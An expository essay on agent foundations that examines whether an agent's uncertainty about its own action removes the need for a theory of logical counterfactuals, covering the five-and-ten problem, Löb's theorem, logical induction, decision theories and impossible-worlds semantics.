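# Logical uncertainty and logical counterfactuals: why not knowing your own action does not tell you what would follow from another

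## Two questions about an agent's own action

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, such as the output of a program whose code one has but has not run. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a false logical statement were true, such as the statement that the program gives a different output from its actual one. Both arise in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal decision-maker would form beliefs and choose, because a decision-maker that is itself a program faces both when it considers what to do next.

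Suppose a deterministic program must output either 5 or 10. It receives a five-dollar bill if it outputs 5 and a ten-dollar bill if it outputs 10, and it values only money. Its code and input together determine its output, and it can read its own source code. Everyone agrees that it should output 10, but it is hard to say what reasoning would lead it to do so. Its reasoning about the ten-dollar bill can involve two questions about itself: "How likely is it that I output 10?" and "What would I get if I output 10?"

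The answer to the first question is a probability about what the code does, and the answer to the second is a sum of money. The program needs a sum for each bill, including the one it will leave on the table. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) points out that a deterministic procedure selects exactly one action. Anyone who asks what "would happen" under another action therefore has to describe a world in which the procedure does something it does not do.

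A common proposal is that dealing with the first question is enough to deal with the second. The program does not yet know its output, so both outputs are possible as far as it knows, and it can consider each in turn. Evaluating this proposal requires some definitions, because "if" in the second question has more than one meaning.

### An agent that is part of its world

A textbook decision problem supplies a set of actions and a function from actions to results, and the agent picks the action with the best result. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems, illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game takes button presses as input and outputs pixels. Alexei can hold the whole game in mind. He may be unsure which game is running, but he always knows what a given game does with a given input. Because he is not part of the game, he never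 has to think about himself.

Their second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to improve and has no function that turns her actions into results. Demski and Garrabrant call an agent in this position an embedded agent. Such an agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. Emmy's action is, in their words, "just another fact about the environment", and this matters for the choice between the bills. She can reason about her action as she would about the weather. But she takes only one action, and it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than alternatives that never occur.

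The program with the two bills is an embedded agent in this sense. Its own code is among the things it has beliefs about.

### Not knowing what one's own code does

A program that has its own source code can still be uncertain about its output, because it may not have worked out what the code computes. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish this logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty, using the example of a computer that has one input wire and one output wire and runs a known algorithm. An observer may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see. This uncertainty is empirical, and resolving it requires an observation. Or the observer may know everything about the set-up but not have worked out the answer the program computes, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. This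 uncertainty is logical, and thinking alone can resolve it.

Probabilities make sense for both. A reasoner with no quick way to compute a late digit of pi should give about 10% to the claim that the digit is a 7, even though the claim is already true or false. Garrabrant and colleagues want to treat claims about programs the same way, such as the claim that a certain program outputs 0 on a certain input. Their logical inductor assigns such probabilities and refines them over time. As Soares and Fallenstein note, a reasoner can know the laws of logic and a program's source code without knowing what the program outputs. The same is true when the program is the reasoner's own, so the program with the two bills may give probability 0.6 to "I output 10" while it is still calculating.

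It can do so only because it is bounded, meaning it has limited time and memory for working things out. A textbook Bayesian reasoner gives probability 1 to every logical truth. If it knew its own code, it would know its own action, and the question "How likely is it that I output 10?" would have a trivial answer.

### What "if" can mean

Reading "if" as logical implication can give the wrong answer to the second question, "What would I get if I output 10?", because "if A then B" is then true whenever A is false. *5-and-10*, an entry on the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an algorithm that looks at all statements of the form "I do X implies that my utility is y", finds the X with the highest y, and does X. The algorithm may deduce that it will never choose five dollars, because ten are worth more. "I choose the five" is then false, so it implies every statement, including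 that choosing the five brings an enormous utility. The algorithm therefore chooses the five. Whether a particular algorithm makes this mistake depends on what it can deduce about itself. A stricter version of the problem concerns a program that searches for formal proofs.

The wiki entry also gives a second informal version of the problem. Suppose I choose the five-dollar bill. I know that I always choose the most money. So if I choose five dollars, five dollars must be more than ten, and therefore I should choose the five. The supposition conflicts with the program's knowledge that it maximizes money and that ten is more than five, so keeping the supposition means dropping one of those beliefs. This reasoning keeps the belief that the program maximizes money and drops the arithmetic. Any sensible person would do the reverse, but the rules of logic do not determine which belief to drop.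 The name "five-and-ten problem" covers both versions and the general difficulty behind them, which is how an agent that can reason about its own behavior can form sane expectations about the bill it does not take.

Probability theory offers another reading of "if". The conditional probability of B given A is the share of A's probability that falls on cases where B holds as well:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

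The ratio is defined only when P(A) is above zero. It is used to calculate an action's conditional expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's probabilities for them given that action. On this reading, "What would I get if I output 10?" means "What should I expect to receive on learning that my output is 10?"

A conditional probability reflects everything that an agent's choice would reveal about the situation, while a counterfactual keeps the situation as it is and changes the choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference with a rational agent who may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill but not both. If we learned that she took the $1, we would guess that she had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if we ask what would have happened had she taken the $1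 instead of the $100, the answer is that she would be poorer.

In that example the antecedent, the part after "if", is false but possible, because her hand could have moved differently without any breach of logic. For a deterministic program with fixed code and fixed input, a false antecedent about its output is logically impossible. If the code yields 10, then "this program outputs 5" is wrong in the same way as an incorrect sum. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to 6288 + 1048 equaling something other than 7336, which happens in no possible world. A counterfactual with such an antecedent is called a logical counterfactual, and also a counterlogical or counterpossible. Demski and Garrabrant's survey lists logical counterfactuals among the open problems of decision theory, and logical uncertainty among the problems of how an agent can model a world larger than itself.

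### Four ways to rate an action

Several decision theories share one formula for the expected utility of an action. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, slightly simplified, it is

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability that o comes about in the hypothetical scenario in which the agent does a. The theories disagree about how to construct that scenario.

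- An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an action by what the action is evidence for, so that P(a ↪ o) is the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a).
- An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) rates an action by what the action causes, and holds fixed everything that the action does not affect.
- An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) rates an action by what would follow if its decision function, the mathematical rule that its code carries out, gave that action as its output.
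- An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, first described, acts on the policy (a rule from possible observations to actions) that looks best before it takes its observations into account.

FDT explicitly relies on logical counterfactuals. *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) gives the example of a traveller stranded in the desert, whom a reliable predictor will rescue only if it predicts that the traveller will pay afterwards. The traveller considers what follows from each possible output of their own algorithm. If it outputs "yes, pay", the traveller gets a rescue worth 1,000 and pays 1, for a total of 999. If it outputs "no", there is no rescue and the total is 0. So the traveller pays. One of these two calculations starts from a false statement about what the algorithm outputs, but the traveller needs both to compare the options.

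There is no agreed theory of how to reason from such a start. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, concede that a full specification of FDT will require one. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by assuming that the agent is given a graph of which facts depend on which logical facts. They also mention that some functional decision theorists hope for an evidential version of FDT, in which the agent would just condition on the statement that its algorithm gives a certain output. Those theorists lacked a definition of conditional probability that works when the statement is false.

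### The argument from uncertainty

Logical uncertainty seems to offer a way around the problem of logical counterfactuals. *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a post on the problem, equates it with the question of how to define probabilities given an action that the agent knows it will not take. If that is the whole problem, an agent that does not know which action it will take would seem not to have it. According to Demski and Garrabrant, a common response to the problem is that no agent is ever completely certain of what it will do. For example, even an AI that has read all of its own code cannot be sure that its hardware will run the code correctly. A bounded agent can also be unsure what its code will output even when the hardware works correctly.

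Written out in steps, the argument from uncertainty runs as follows.

1. A bounded agent is uncertain of its action until it has decided.
2. So every available action has positive probability, and its conditional expected utility has a definite value.
3. That value is the right one to choose by.
4. So the agent needs no account of logical counterfactuals.

The argument works for the two bills. Suppose that partway through its calculation, the program has P(5) = 0.4 and P(10) = 0.6. It knows the payment rules, so it assigns the whole 0.4 to the case where it outputs 5 and receives five dollars. The probability of receiving five dollars given the output 5 is then 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, and the conditional expected utility of that output is 5. Similarly, the probability of receiving ten dollars given the output 10 is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, so the conditional expected utility of that output is 10. The program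 therefore outputs 10, which has the higher conditional expected utility.

The starting probabilities cancel. If the program had given only 0.01 to the output 10, the ratio would have been 0.01 / 0.01 and the estimate would still have been 10. The argument needs only one fact from the first question, that each action has a probability above zero. The program can also calculate its expected payoff before it knows its choice, which is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 dollars, but this forecast doesn't help it decide which bill to take.

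An agent following CDT or FDT would reach the same two estimates. Yudkowsky and Soares show that EDT, CDT and FDT agree when everything that correlates with the agent's action does so because the action causes it. That condition holds here because the payment depends on the output, and nobody has predicted the output or copied the program. So the program's conditional estimate for the five-dollar bill is also the one a theory of logical counterfactuals should give, and the program found it without such a theory.

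Different sections test different steps of the argument. "What each problem asks for, and why solving one leaves the other" comes first and covers the conclusion, step 4. "Can a bounded agent know its action before it acts?" covers step 1 and the move from it to step 2. "Why a positive probability does not make the estimate right" gives the objections to step 3, and "The case that conditioning is enough" gives its best defense. Between those two, "Keeping the agent uncertain by design" discusses agents whose designers force steps 1 and 2 to be true. "Building counterfactuals from earlier ignorance" returns to step 4 with a proposal to make counterfactuals out of uncertainty, and "Where the two problems have been run together" discusses writers who have gone from step 1 to step 4 without addressing step 3.

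## What each problem asks for, and why solving one leaves the other

According to the argument from uncertainty, an agent that can handle uncertainty about its own output needs no account of logical counterfactuals. One way to test this is to look for answers to counterfactual questions in a worked-out theory of logical uncertainty. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a good test case because they proved many of its properties and also said what it leaves open.

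### What a theory of logical uncertainty must deliver

A textbook Bayesian reasoner has to be certain of every logical truth, because it follows the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Every statement implies every logical truth, so if a late digit of pi is in fact a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and the reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner with limited computing power can't do this. The statistician I. J. Good recognized this problem in 1950. Later writers suggested suspending the rule until someone proves the implication, but that leaves open what probability the reasoner should give the digit in the meantime.

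Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner buys and sells shares at its own prices, so a price of 75 cents on a given day means it gives the sentence a probability of 0.75 that day.

Meanwhile, a slow "deductive process" publishes theorems. By day n, it might have published every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A good reasoner should give theorems high prices long before their proofs arrive, rather than wait for the process to publish them.

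Traders put pressure on the prices. A trader is a strategy that uses the day and the history of prices to produce orders to buy and sell. The time it takes to compute its orders for day n may grow only polynomially in n, which rules out traders that win through unlimited computing power. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, because otherwise there might be no price at which the market could settle. For example, a sentence might mean "my price today is below 50 cents". The sentence is true and its share is worth a dollar at any price below 50 cents, but it is false and its share is worthless at 50 cents or more. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would make every price wrong. If its orders change continuously instead, it must pass through a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and the market can settle there.

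A trader exploits the market if its possible losses over all days are bounded but its possible gains are not. The possible gains and losses on each day are found by valuing the trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that fits the theorems published so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is published on day t, the trader has never risked more than 50 cents times t, and it gains 50 cents every day from then on.

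A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) present this one condition as the source of all the good properties they prove. The original paper shows that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

Logical inductors have been proved to learn some patterns faster than the individual cases can be checked. Imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and that takes vastly longer on each larger input. Running the program on any single input proves the claim for that input. From some point on, a logical inductor gives a probability close to 1 to "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" by day n at the latest, however long after day n the run would finish. If it kept failing to do so, a trader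 could repeatedly buy the cheap shares, wait for the proofs, and collect a dollar on each.

The prices also come to reflect the logical relations between sentences. Even if nobody can predict which of the three outputs will appear, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" will eventually add up to about 1. Every price converges, and the limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution that gives 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence that the axioms refute.

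These guarantees hold only in the long run. If someone replaced all of a logical inductor's beliefs on the 23rd day with zeros, it would still count as a logical inductor. Even so, a logical inductor provides the kind of probabilities needed to answer "How likely is it that I output 10?" They cover outputs that nobody has computed yet, fit together, and improve with thought.

### The item that logical induction leaves open

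Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that writers on the subject have wanted in a good reasoner. They designed logical induction to meet two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten others followed. These twelve do not include Desideratum 16, which is that a good reasoner should give reasonable answers to questions about contradictory states of affairs.

Their example is Fermat's last theorem. In 1993, a mathematician who was asked what would follow if the theorem were false would have mentioned an unexpected kind of elliptic curve, one that is not modular. The theorem has since been proved, so its falsehood now logically implies that 1 = 2. The earlier answer still seems more sensible, and a good reasoner should be able to give it even after the proof.

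The paper gives a reason for hope that closely resembles the argument from uncertainty. Until a theorem is proved, the market's prices must allow for the possibility that it is false. If the proof takes a long time, the prices conditional on the theorem being false have probably become reasonable by then. But the paper could not prove this, and the details of its theory show why.

In the limit, a refutable sentence has probability 0, so the ratio that defines a probability conditional on it becomes 0/0. The paper sets the value to 1 in this case, on the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. If the program with the two bills will in fact output 10, then conditional on its outputting 5, the limiting prices give probability 1 to "it receives five dollars" and also to "it receives a million dollars".

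The theorem about conditioning does not help either. It states that a logical inductor conditioned on a sentence is a logical inductor for the axioms plus that sentence. If the sentence is refutable, the enlarged set of axioms is contradictory. Once the deductive process has exposed the contradiction, no assignment of truth values fits all the published sentences, so a trader's holdings cannot be valued and no trader can make unlimited gains. Any prices then satisfy the logical induction criterion, so the theorem is still true but does not constrain the conditional probabilities.

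The conditional prices are meaningful before the refutation arrives, and a defender of the argument from uncertainty will say the agent is at this stage. Even then, the early ratios can be odd. In the paper's example, a market that has not yet learned how "and" works for two particular sentences may price one of them at 0.01 and the conjunction of both at 0.12. The conditional probability would then be 1,200 percent, so the definition caps it at 1.

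Logical induction is a first attempt at a theory of logical uncertainty, but a better theory would not meet Desideratum 16 either. A simple example with a coin shows that the gap would remain even if the probabilities were perfect.

### One set of probabilities, two counterfactuals

The example comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Counterfactuals, thick and thin*. A tossed coin lies under a cup, and you guess how it landed. A right guess pays $1. Your guess is as likely to be heads as tails, and it is independent of the coin. Besides the guess and the coin, one can consider whether the two match. (Logicians call the variable that records a mismatch the XOR, or exclusive or, of the guess and the coin.) The four cases are equally likely:

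| Guess | Coin | Guess and coin | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Match | 1/4 |
| Heads | Tails | Differ | 1/4 |
| Tails | Heads | Differ | 1/4 |
| Tails | Tails | Match | 1/4 |

The guess carries no information about the coin, since the coin is tails half the time whether you guess heads or tails. The guess also carries no information about whether there is a match, so the probabilities give no basis for treating the coin and the match differently.

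Suppose you guessed heads and the coin turns out to be tails. If you had guessed tails and the coin had stayed the same, you would have won $1. If the mismatch between guess and coin had stayed the same instead, the coin would have been heads and you would have won nothing. Both answers are consistent with the table. Given a guess of tails, the coin is tails half the time, so the conditional expected payoff is 50 cents, which matches neither answer.

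We know the first answer is correct because the coin was already lying there and guessing does not change it. But this is knowledge about what depends on what, which the table does not contain. The post calls any rule that respects the probabilities a "thin" counterfactual. In the simplest version, the rule assigns each possible guess a rearrangement of the coin's two faces. To move from the actual guess to the alternative, it undoes the actual guess's rearrangement and applies the other's. Leaving the faces alone for both guesses holds the coin fixed, while swapping them only for a guess of heads holds fixed whether the guess matches the coin. A "thick" counterfactual picks out the better rule. Causal models do this for physical events, but according to the post, which dates from 2018 at the latest, nobody had managed it for logical uncertainty, where the best available tool was the joint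 distribution that logical induction provides.

The same example works in logic. Suppose a program guesses whether a very late digit of pi is odd or even. A reasoner that can predict neither the guess nor the digit gives each of the four combinations probability 1/4. Now suppose the program guesses even and the digit is odd. Had the program guessed odd, it would have been right, because pi does not depend on the program. But the four probabilities do not rule out the other answer, that the digit would have changed as well.

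As a remedy, one reader of the post suggested ordering all sentences by simplicity and always holding the simpler one fixed. But the same reader noted that if we take the match as basic and define the coin by combining the match with the guess, the coin becomes the more complicated one. The ordering would therefore need a justification from outside the probabilities.

Before you lift the cup, a guess of tails is worth 50 cents on average under both rules, and conditioning gives the same figure. The example therefore shows that probabilities do not determine what would have happened, but it does not show that an agent who conditions will choose badly. The averages differ once the guess and the coin are correlated. If guesses match the coin nine times in ten, learning that you guessed tails makes it 90% likely that the coin shows tails, whereas holding the covered coin fixed leaves that probability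 at 50%.

Holding everything else fixed is not always right either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning agents that are part of their environment, points out that classical game theory evaluates a change in one player's behavior while holding the other players' policies fixed. This can be inaccurate when the policies are functionally related, for instance because two players run the same code. The paper therefore models the possible functional relations explicitly and uses them to evaluate changes in behavior. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The paper separates the agents' beliefs about the world from the agreed method for evaluating counterfactuals, and the coin example explains why it has to.

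### A counterfactual problem with no probabilities in it

If handling logical uncertainty were all there was to logical counterfactuals, an agent that assigned no probabilities at all should have no distinct problem with them. The strict version of the five-and-ten problem is about such an agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe two programs that have access to each other's code. The first, A, is the agent. The second, U, is the universe, and it returns whatever number A outputs. A's instructions are these:

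1. Spend a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A outputs 5 then U returns x, and if A outputs 10 then U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

One would expect the search to find no proof that five dollars is the better choice, so that A outputs 10. In fact A outputs 5, provided that it searches for long enough. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns a sentence P and a theory strong enough to reason about its own proofs, and states that if the theory proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P itself. With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem reads:

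□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5 then U returns 5, and if A outputs 10 then U returns 0". The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. A's search will then find a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, A outputs 5.
3. U returns what A outputs, so U returns 5. This makes the first half of P true.
4. A does not output 10. The second half of P is an implication with a false antecedent, so it is true as well.
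5. Hence, if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the code of the two programs, so the theory can prove this.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. A finds the proof and outputs 5.

A has proved that taking the ten dollars would yield nothing, but the statement is true only because A does not take them. This is a spurious counterfactual, a false estimate of what an untaken action would yield. The estimate persists because it keeps the agent from taking the action, and the LessWrong wiki entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* describes such estimates as self-fulfilling. Further thought does not help A, because every step of its proof is valid.

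Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, but A stops searching after a fixed time, so step 2 needs care. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

Another post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, raises a different objection to step 2. Even if a proof of P exists, the agent may not act on it, because its search may first find another proof that makes it stop and take the ten dollars. The agent cannot rule this out in advance, because it would have to prove that its theory never has a short disproof of something the theory also proves. The objection would not apply to an agent built to look only for a proof of P, but that agent would be rigged to take the five dollars.

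The objection is sound for an agent that acts on the first comparison it proves, whichever option it favors. It doesn't apply to A, because A ignores proofs that favor the ten dollars and acts only on proofs that make it output 5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by building in this asymmetry. They also consider an even-handed agent that tries short proofs first. It takes the ten dollars, because a short proof from U's code shows that each output earns its face value. But suppose we replace U with a more convoluted program that provably does the same thing. The proof that each output earns its face value now has to work through the convoluted code, while a spurious proof can bypass it. The shortest proof is then a spurious one, so the even-handed agent is safe only when its world is easy to analyze.

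A defender of the argument from uncertainty may reply that A goes wrong because it has no probabilities, and that it would do better with conditional probabilities than with implications. That may be so, but the defender is then proposing conditional probabilities as the right reading of "if". An account of logical counterfactuals supplies such a reading, so the proposal has to be judged as an account of that kind.

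### Why a proof-based agent can choose well and judge badly

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a LessWrong post from 2011, explains the general difficulty by contrasting "silly" and "serious" counterfactuals. In a deterministic universe, reading "if" as implication makes it true that any action other than the actual one would have made Santa Claus appear. This is also provable if a computer could simulate the universe. Nobody could say exactly how such a statement differs from a serious one.

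Readers of the post proposed two tests. Under the first, an implication is silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its antecedent. The post's author answered that one can alter the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and so make the test fail because of Löb's theorem. Under the second, an implication is serious if it follows from the universe's code without using the agent's code. The author replied that the agent may not receive the two separately, and may first have to find its own copies in the universe's code.

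Soares and Fallenstein show what can be done without such a test. Their proof-based version of updateless decision theory (UDT) uses Peano arithmetic and a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops and therefore whether a given sentence has a proof. Given a description of an environment and of an agent's algorithm, the procedure is meant to identify the agent's best policy. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, checks each policy in turn to see whether Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent selects this policy, this outcome results". It returns the first policy for which there is such a proof. If there is none for any policy and outcome, it returns the first policy on the list.

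Suppose that the policies are High, Med and Low, with outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and that the agent is a program that always outputs Low. High would have served it best. But Peano arithmetic proves that this program does not select Med, and therefore proves that if it selects Med, the outcome is 3. When the procedure searches for a way to obtain 3, both High and Med qualify. It names whichever comes first on its list as the best policy, so it gives the right answer only if High is listed before Med.

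The procedure does much better when it has to find a policy for itself. It then selects the policy with the best provable outcome. Suppose it returns a policy because it has found a proof that selecting this policy leads to a certain outcome. Returning the policy makes the antecedent true, so if Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the outcome occurs. Since the search runs from the best outcome downward, no policy has a better provable outcome. Soares and Fallenstein, who credit the analysis to Benson-Tilsen, rest it on the consistency of Peano arithmetic. With a halting oracle, the argument needs the stronger assumption of soundness, that the theory proves no falsehoods. In a similar proof in the 2011 post, "inconsistent" was changed to "unsound" after a reader pointed this out.

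The five-and-ten agent relies on a statement about taking the ten dollars but then takes the five, so nothing ever shows the statement to be false. The UDT procedure relies only on a statement about the policy it goes on to adopt. Faced with the two bills, it would first look for a proof that some policy yields ten dollars. It could not choose the five-dollar bill at this stage, because Peano arithmetic would then have proved the falsehood that taking the five yields ten dollars. It therefore takes the ten.

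So a proof-based agent can choose well without a correct account of what its other options would have led to. This gives some support to the view that agents can do without logical counterfactuals. But the procedure works only with an oracle that no computer can provide and a provable outcome, which may not exist in an environment with chance events. Soares and Fallenstein expect that a version for such environments would have to condition on the agent's selecting each policy, which again raises the question of what to do when the agent has probability zero of selecting a policy.

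The always-Low program also shows that the procedure's good choices do not come from a general ability to evaluate actions. If the procedure can prove what an agent will do, its conclusions about that agent's alternatives are unreliable. Soares and Fallenstein question whether it makes sense to ask about alternatives for such a simple program, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent. Even if it wouldn't, the environment and its payoffs are the same whichever program is the agent, and an observer can see immediately that the payoff for High is 3.

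### Impossible suppositions

Philosophers of language have debated a related problem about counterfactuals with impossible antecedents. On the standard accounts, Robert Stalnaker's from 1968 and David Lewis's from 1973, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, no such world exists to serve as a counterexample, so on these accounts the statement is true whatever B is. Philosophers call such statements vacuously true, and vacuism is the view that all counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are vacuously true.

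An agent cannot rank its actions by vacuously true statements. If a program's code yields 10, then all of these are true on the standard view: had it output 5, it would have received five dollars; had it output 5, it would have received nothing; had it output 5, it would have received a million dollars. As with implication, the untaken action can have any value.

Timothy Williamson, among others, defends vacuism. He attributes the impression that some of these statements are false to a rule of thumb that works well for possible antecedents but misleads us about impossible ones. Proof by contradiction gives the view some support, because it draws consequences from an impossible supposition and works even if every statement about what would follow from that supposition is true. But an agent that compares actions needs some of these statements to be false. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts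 to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, therefore present the study of counterpossibles as necessary for a decision theory that suits agents embedded in their environments.

Non-vacuists hold that some counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are true and others false. They usually account for this by adding impossible worlds, where some impossible things are true, and extending the similarity ordering to include them. In the impossible world most like ours in which the program outputs 5, the payment rules are presumably unchanged, so the program receives five dollars. "Had it output 5, it would have received a million dollars" is then false, as it should be. Other non-vacuists, such as French, Girard and Ripley in *Classical Counterpossibles* (2022), look for a treatment that stays within classical logic. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) is a more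 recent contribution to the debate.

A non-vacuist semantics with impossible worlds allows an agent's question to have an answer of the right form, but it doesn't determine which impossible worlds are most similar to ours. In the coin example, the agent still needs to know whether, in the most similar world where the program guesses differently, pi keeps its digits or the mismatch remains. The semantics also leaves open two questions from Soares and Fallenstein: which laws of logic would break if a deterministic algorithm had a different output, and how this would affect other algorithms.

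Functional decision theory has the same gap, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz noted in a 2018 review. He also questioned whether the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. If supposing something possible would serve the same purpose, the standard accounts of counterfactuals would be enough.

### A fully known program

People easily evaluate impossible suppositions about programs, even when no uncertainty is left. Suppose you know all the code of a tic-tac-toe program. Its opponent, which never makes a mistake, opens in a corner, and the program always replies on the edge of the board and loses. If it had replied in the center, it would have drawn, because the center is the only reply to a corner opening that does not lose. You can be certain of this while also being certain that the program plays on the edge.

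Someone who knows the program's code can still work out what would happen if it made a different move. They set the code aside, keep the rules of the game and the opponent's skill, and reason from those. If they kept the code as a premise, they would be supposing a contradiction, from which everything follows. The answer depends on which facts they keep, and they don't need a probability for the program's move to reach it.

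The choice is easy here because the rules of tic-tac-toe assign a result to every sequence of moves, including moves that this program never makes. An embedded agent has no such rules for its world. The two problems can therefore occur separately or together, as these cases show:

| Case | Logical uncertainty | Logically false supposition |
|---|---|---|
| Alexei plays a video game that he can hold in his mind | None. He knows what each button does in each possible game | None. Every button press is a possible input to the game |
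| A reasoner estimates a late digit of pi | Yes, about the digit | None. The reasoner only wants to know what the digit is |
| An observer who knows a tic-tac-toe program completely asks about a different move | None. The observer knows the program's move | Yes, that the program moves elsewhere |
| The program with the two bills has not finished its calculation | Yes, about its own output | Yes, that it outputs the number that its code does not yield |

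## Can a bounded agent know its action before it acts?

The argument from uncertainty starts from the claims that a bounded agent is uncertain of its action until it decides (step 1) and that every available action therefore has a positive probability (step 2). If the program with the two bills learns too early that it will not output 5, its estimate for the five-dollar bill is no longer meaningful.

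### The zero denominator

Suppose the program has worked out that it will output 10. It then gives probability 0 to "I output 5", and also to "I output 5 and receive five dollars". The conditional probability of receiving five dollars given the output 5 becomes

P(receive $5 and output 5) / P(output 5) = 0/0

which has no value. Demski and Garrabrant call this a divide-by-zero error and trace it to the agent's knowledge of its own behavior.

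This is harmless if the program has compared the bills and so knows it will take the ten dollars, since it no longer needs an estimate for the five. But the program may foresee its action before comparing them, and that action may be the worse one. Jessica Taylor describes such a case in her 2018 post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) is certain that it always takes the five dollars, so its estimate for the ten is arbitrary. If that estimate is low, the agent takes the five, and its certainty was correct.

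Step 2 can also fail when step 1 is true. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, imagines a restaurant that serves red wine, white wine and shots of petrol. A diner may be unsure which wine she will order but certain that she won't order the petrol, so she gives that option probability zero. Step 2 requires that she has not ruled out any option.

### Simulation and its shortcuts

One argument for step 1 is that a program cannot learn its output by simulating itself to the end. Suppose it answers after T steps. If it runs a complete copy of itself before answering, the copy needs at least T steps to answer, and the program needs at least one more step to use that answer. T would then have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible. In practice, the copy would start its own simulation, and so on without end.

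Taylor raises this problem for an EDT agent that constructs every possible world and then conditions on an action. Each world contains a running copy of the agent's algorithm, so the construction never finishes unless the designer specifies a way to reach a self-consistent answer. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy made a related argument in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An agent has to work with all its hypotheses about the world, so each hypothesis must be simpler to compute than the agent itself. The agent is therefore too complex to be included in its own hypothesis space.

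But it is sometimes possible to work out what a program outputs without running it. Suppose a program does a billion steps of arithmetic, discards the result and outputs 10. Anyone can find out the output by reading the last line, and so can the program if it reads its own code at the start. In the strict five-and-ten problem, a less artificial case, Löb's theorem shows that the agent outputs 5, so nobody has to run its long search for proofs to find out. Many programs have no such shortcut, so the simulation argument does show that an agent cannot always foresee its action, but not that it never can.

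An agent can also notice a regularity in its choices. A program that has taken the larger bill a thousand times has good reason to expect to do so again. *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (Demski, 2018) considers agents that learn to predict their own actions accurately. It also notes that an agent whose estimates for two actions differ significantly can predict its choice, because it can predict which estimate will be higher. Regularities are a bigger problem for step 1 than for step 2. They may raise the probability of the output 10 to 0.999, but this leaves 0.001 for the output 5, so the ratio is still defined. A proof that the program outputs 10 would reduce the denominator to zero and leave the ratio undefined.

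### Predictions that an agent defies

Kosoy argues that even someone with a faster computer, who could run an agent's program in advance, can't tell the agent what it will do, because the agent may listen to the prediction and do the opposite. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses a similar general claim, that a free agent's action can't always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if its decision procedure involves no chance. In the post's example, a machine shows Bob its prediction and Bob does the opposite.

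Whether an announced prediction can come true depends on how the agent responds to it. With two possible outputs, there are four ways to respond:

| The agent's rule | Output if told "5" | Output if told "10" | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always output 5 | 5 | 5 | "5" |
| Always output 10 | 10 | 10 | "10" |
| Do as predicted | 5 | 10 | Either |
| Do the opposite | 10 | 5 | Neither |

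Only an agent that always does the opposite of what it is told it will do can make every announced prediction false, and an agent that wants money and knows the payment rules has no reason to do this. If someone tells it that it will take the ten dollars, it takes them. An observer who keeps the prediction secret can predict even a defiant agent.

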